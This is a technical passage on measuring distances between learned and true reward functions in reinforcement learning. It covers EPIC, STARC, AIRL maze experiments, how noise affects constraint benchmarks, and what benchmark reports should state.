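The distance D between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that the reward lost by optimizing one function instead of the other is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the transitions used to compute D rarely include those the agents encounter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is 1,600K‖R‖D, so it is useful mainly as a guarantee that the loss disappears as D approaches zero.

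The random draws in the first step include transitions that could never happen. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), a learned reward is inaccurate on these transitions, which lie outside its training data. The paper's alternative uses a model of the environment to avoid them. Estimates may also be less reliable at low noise, because a deterministic simulator produces fewer distinct transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies comparisons with few sampled transitions.

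The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues take the environment's dynamics into account as well. One version first calculates

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′)]

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy and the average is over the next states S′ that can really follow. It then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the worst possible loss, and that a large distance means that some loss is possible. EPIC's bound covers only optimal policies, and EPIC gives no guarantee in the second direction.

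STARC depends on the dynamics, so the distance can change with the noise level used to calculate it. In the earlier example, a risky path gives 2 or −4 with equal probability, and the learned reward is −1 for both outcomes. In the noisy environment both rewards average −1, so each policy has the same expected total under either reward, and the STARC distance is zero. If the good outcome becomes certain in a calm environment, the true reward is 2 but the learned reward is still −1. A learned reward can therefore score perfectly under its training noise and fail in a calmer environment. Researchers should calculate the distance for the environment where the agent will work, or for both that and the training environment.

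These distances suit constraints less well. They ignore scale, but doubling a cost while keeping the budget halves what the agent may do.

### A good score with a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with actual training in the maze Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL, where a point has to get around a wall. They learned rewards in four ways, trained new policies on each finished reward with nine seeds, and repeated this after moving the wall. AIRL also trains a policy alongside the reward, and the table shows that policy's score separately. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

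| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

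Both AIRL rewards look as good as the true reward when judged by the policies that trained alongside them. But new policies trained on those rewards did badly, even in the same maze with the same dynamics. Gleave and colleagues think the rewards were reasonable for the movements the first policies made, but not for those of an untrained policy. Fu and colleagues had found that the state-only reward did transfer in this maze, so the result may depend on details of the training. Even so, most noise sweeps could miss this kind of failure, because they score the policy that trained alongside the objective.

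Ranking two constraints by the behaviour they produce can also put the less accurate one first. In a half-cheetah task without noise, the method of Gaurav and colleagues had a constraint error of 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the network of Anwar and colleagues. But the network's agents matched the expert's behaviour better, with a mismatch of 7.5 compared with 10.2, though both mismatches vary a lot between seeds. Gaurav and colleagues attribute their method's larger mismatch to the policy training, which did not find the best behaviour that their more accurate constraint allowed.

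Direct tests can also miss errors in places the test data doesn't cover. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it scored about −30. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on transitions from random movement and practically zero on those from an expert, because neither goes near the spot. With a mixture of both, the distance rose to 0.40. In a noise sweep, researchers should test every objective on the same broad set of transitions. If they test each one on the data from its own training, the noisy runs get a harder test than the noise-free ones.

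Noise in a test can reveal a fault in a learned reward or hide it. In a 3 × 3 grid example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards lead to the same best route when the agent never slips, although their EPIC distance is 0.27. When slips are likely, one of the rewards makes it worthwhile to accept a penalty of 1 for a detour that stays away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. A test without slips would miss this difference. But if every action led to a random state, all policies would earn the same, and the test could not expose a bad reward.

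### How much noise benchmarks contain

An average score over Liu and colleagues' whole benchmark combines deterministic robot tasks with random highway tasks. Newer collections such as *Robust Gymnasium* and *STORI* add disturbances on purpose, so their scores are hard to interpret without the disturbance settings.

The same amount of noise can have little effect in one task and a large effect in another. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) varied the slip probability. Noise had little effect on failures or reward in Pillar, a task they built in the robot simulator Safety Gym, where the agent has to get around one large obstacle. Failures rose with the noise in their grid world, where the agent starts next to lava.

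The grid world also shows that a stricter objective can go together with more failures. The agent in *ROSARL* works out for itself how large the penalty for touching lava should be. In theory, the smallest sufficient penalty is

(lowest reward − highest reward) × D/C

unless the lowest ordinary reward is already worse. D is the longest time that an episode can be expected to take. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, so it falls as slips become more frequent, and halving it doubles the penalty. As the theory suggests, the agents learned larger penalties in noisier versions of the grid and took longer, safer routes. They still failed more often, because no penalty can prevent every slip next to the lava.

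Noise can also change which method looks best. In the half-cheetah task, the benchmark's four methods rank the same without noise as in Xu and Liu's published results for σ = 0.1. But adding noise moves GACL from the lowest violation rate to the highest in the swimmer task, and from the highest to the lowest in the pendulum task. These reversals mean less than they seem to, because under noise all four methods have violation rates of about 90% in both tasks, and small differences decide the order. A benchmark should use a noise level at which an agent with the true constraint still does clearly better than one that ignores it.

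### What a benchmark report should state

- Where the noise enters, how large it is per step, and how far it typically carries an agent in one episode compared with the distance to the forbidden zone.
- Whether the expert experienced the same noise, and whether the researchers discarded demonstrations with violations.
- Whether the violation rate counts episodes or time steps, and whether an episode ends at the first violation.
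- Violation rates and rewards in all four cells, from new policies trained on the frozen objective.
- The same scores for an agent that knows the true constraint and for one that ignores it.
- How many harmless states the constraint forbids and how many dangerous ones it allows or, if nobody knows the true constraint, how much of the experts' unused data it forbids.
- The number of seeds and the spread between them.
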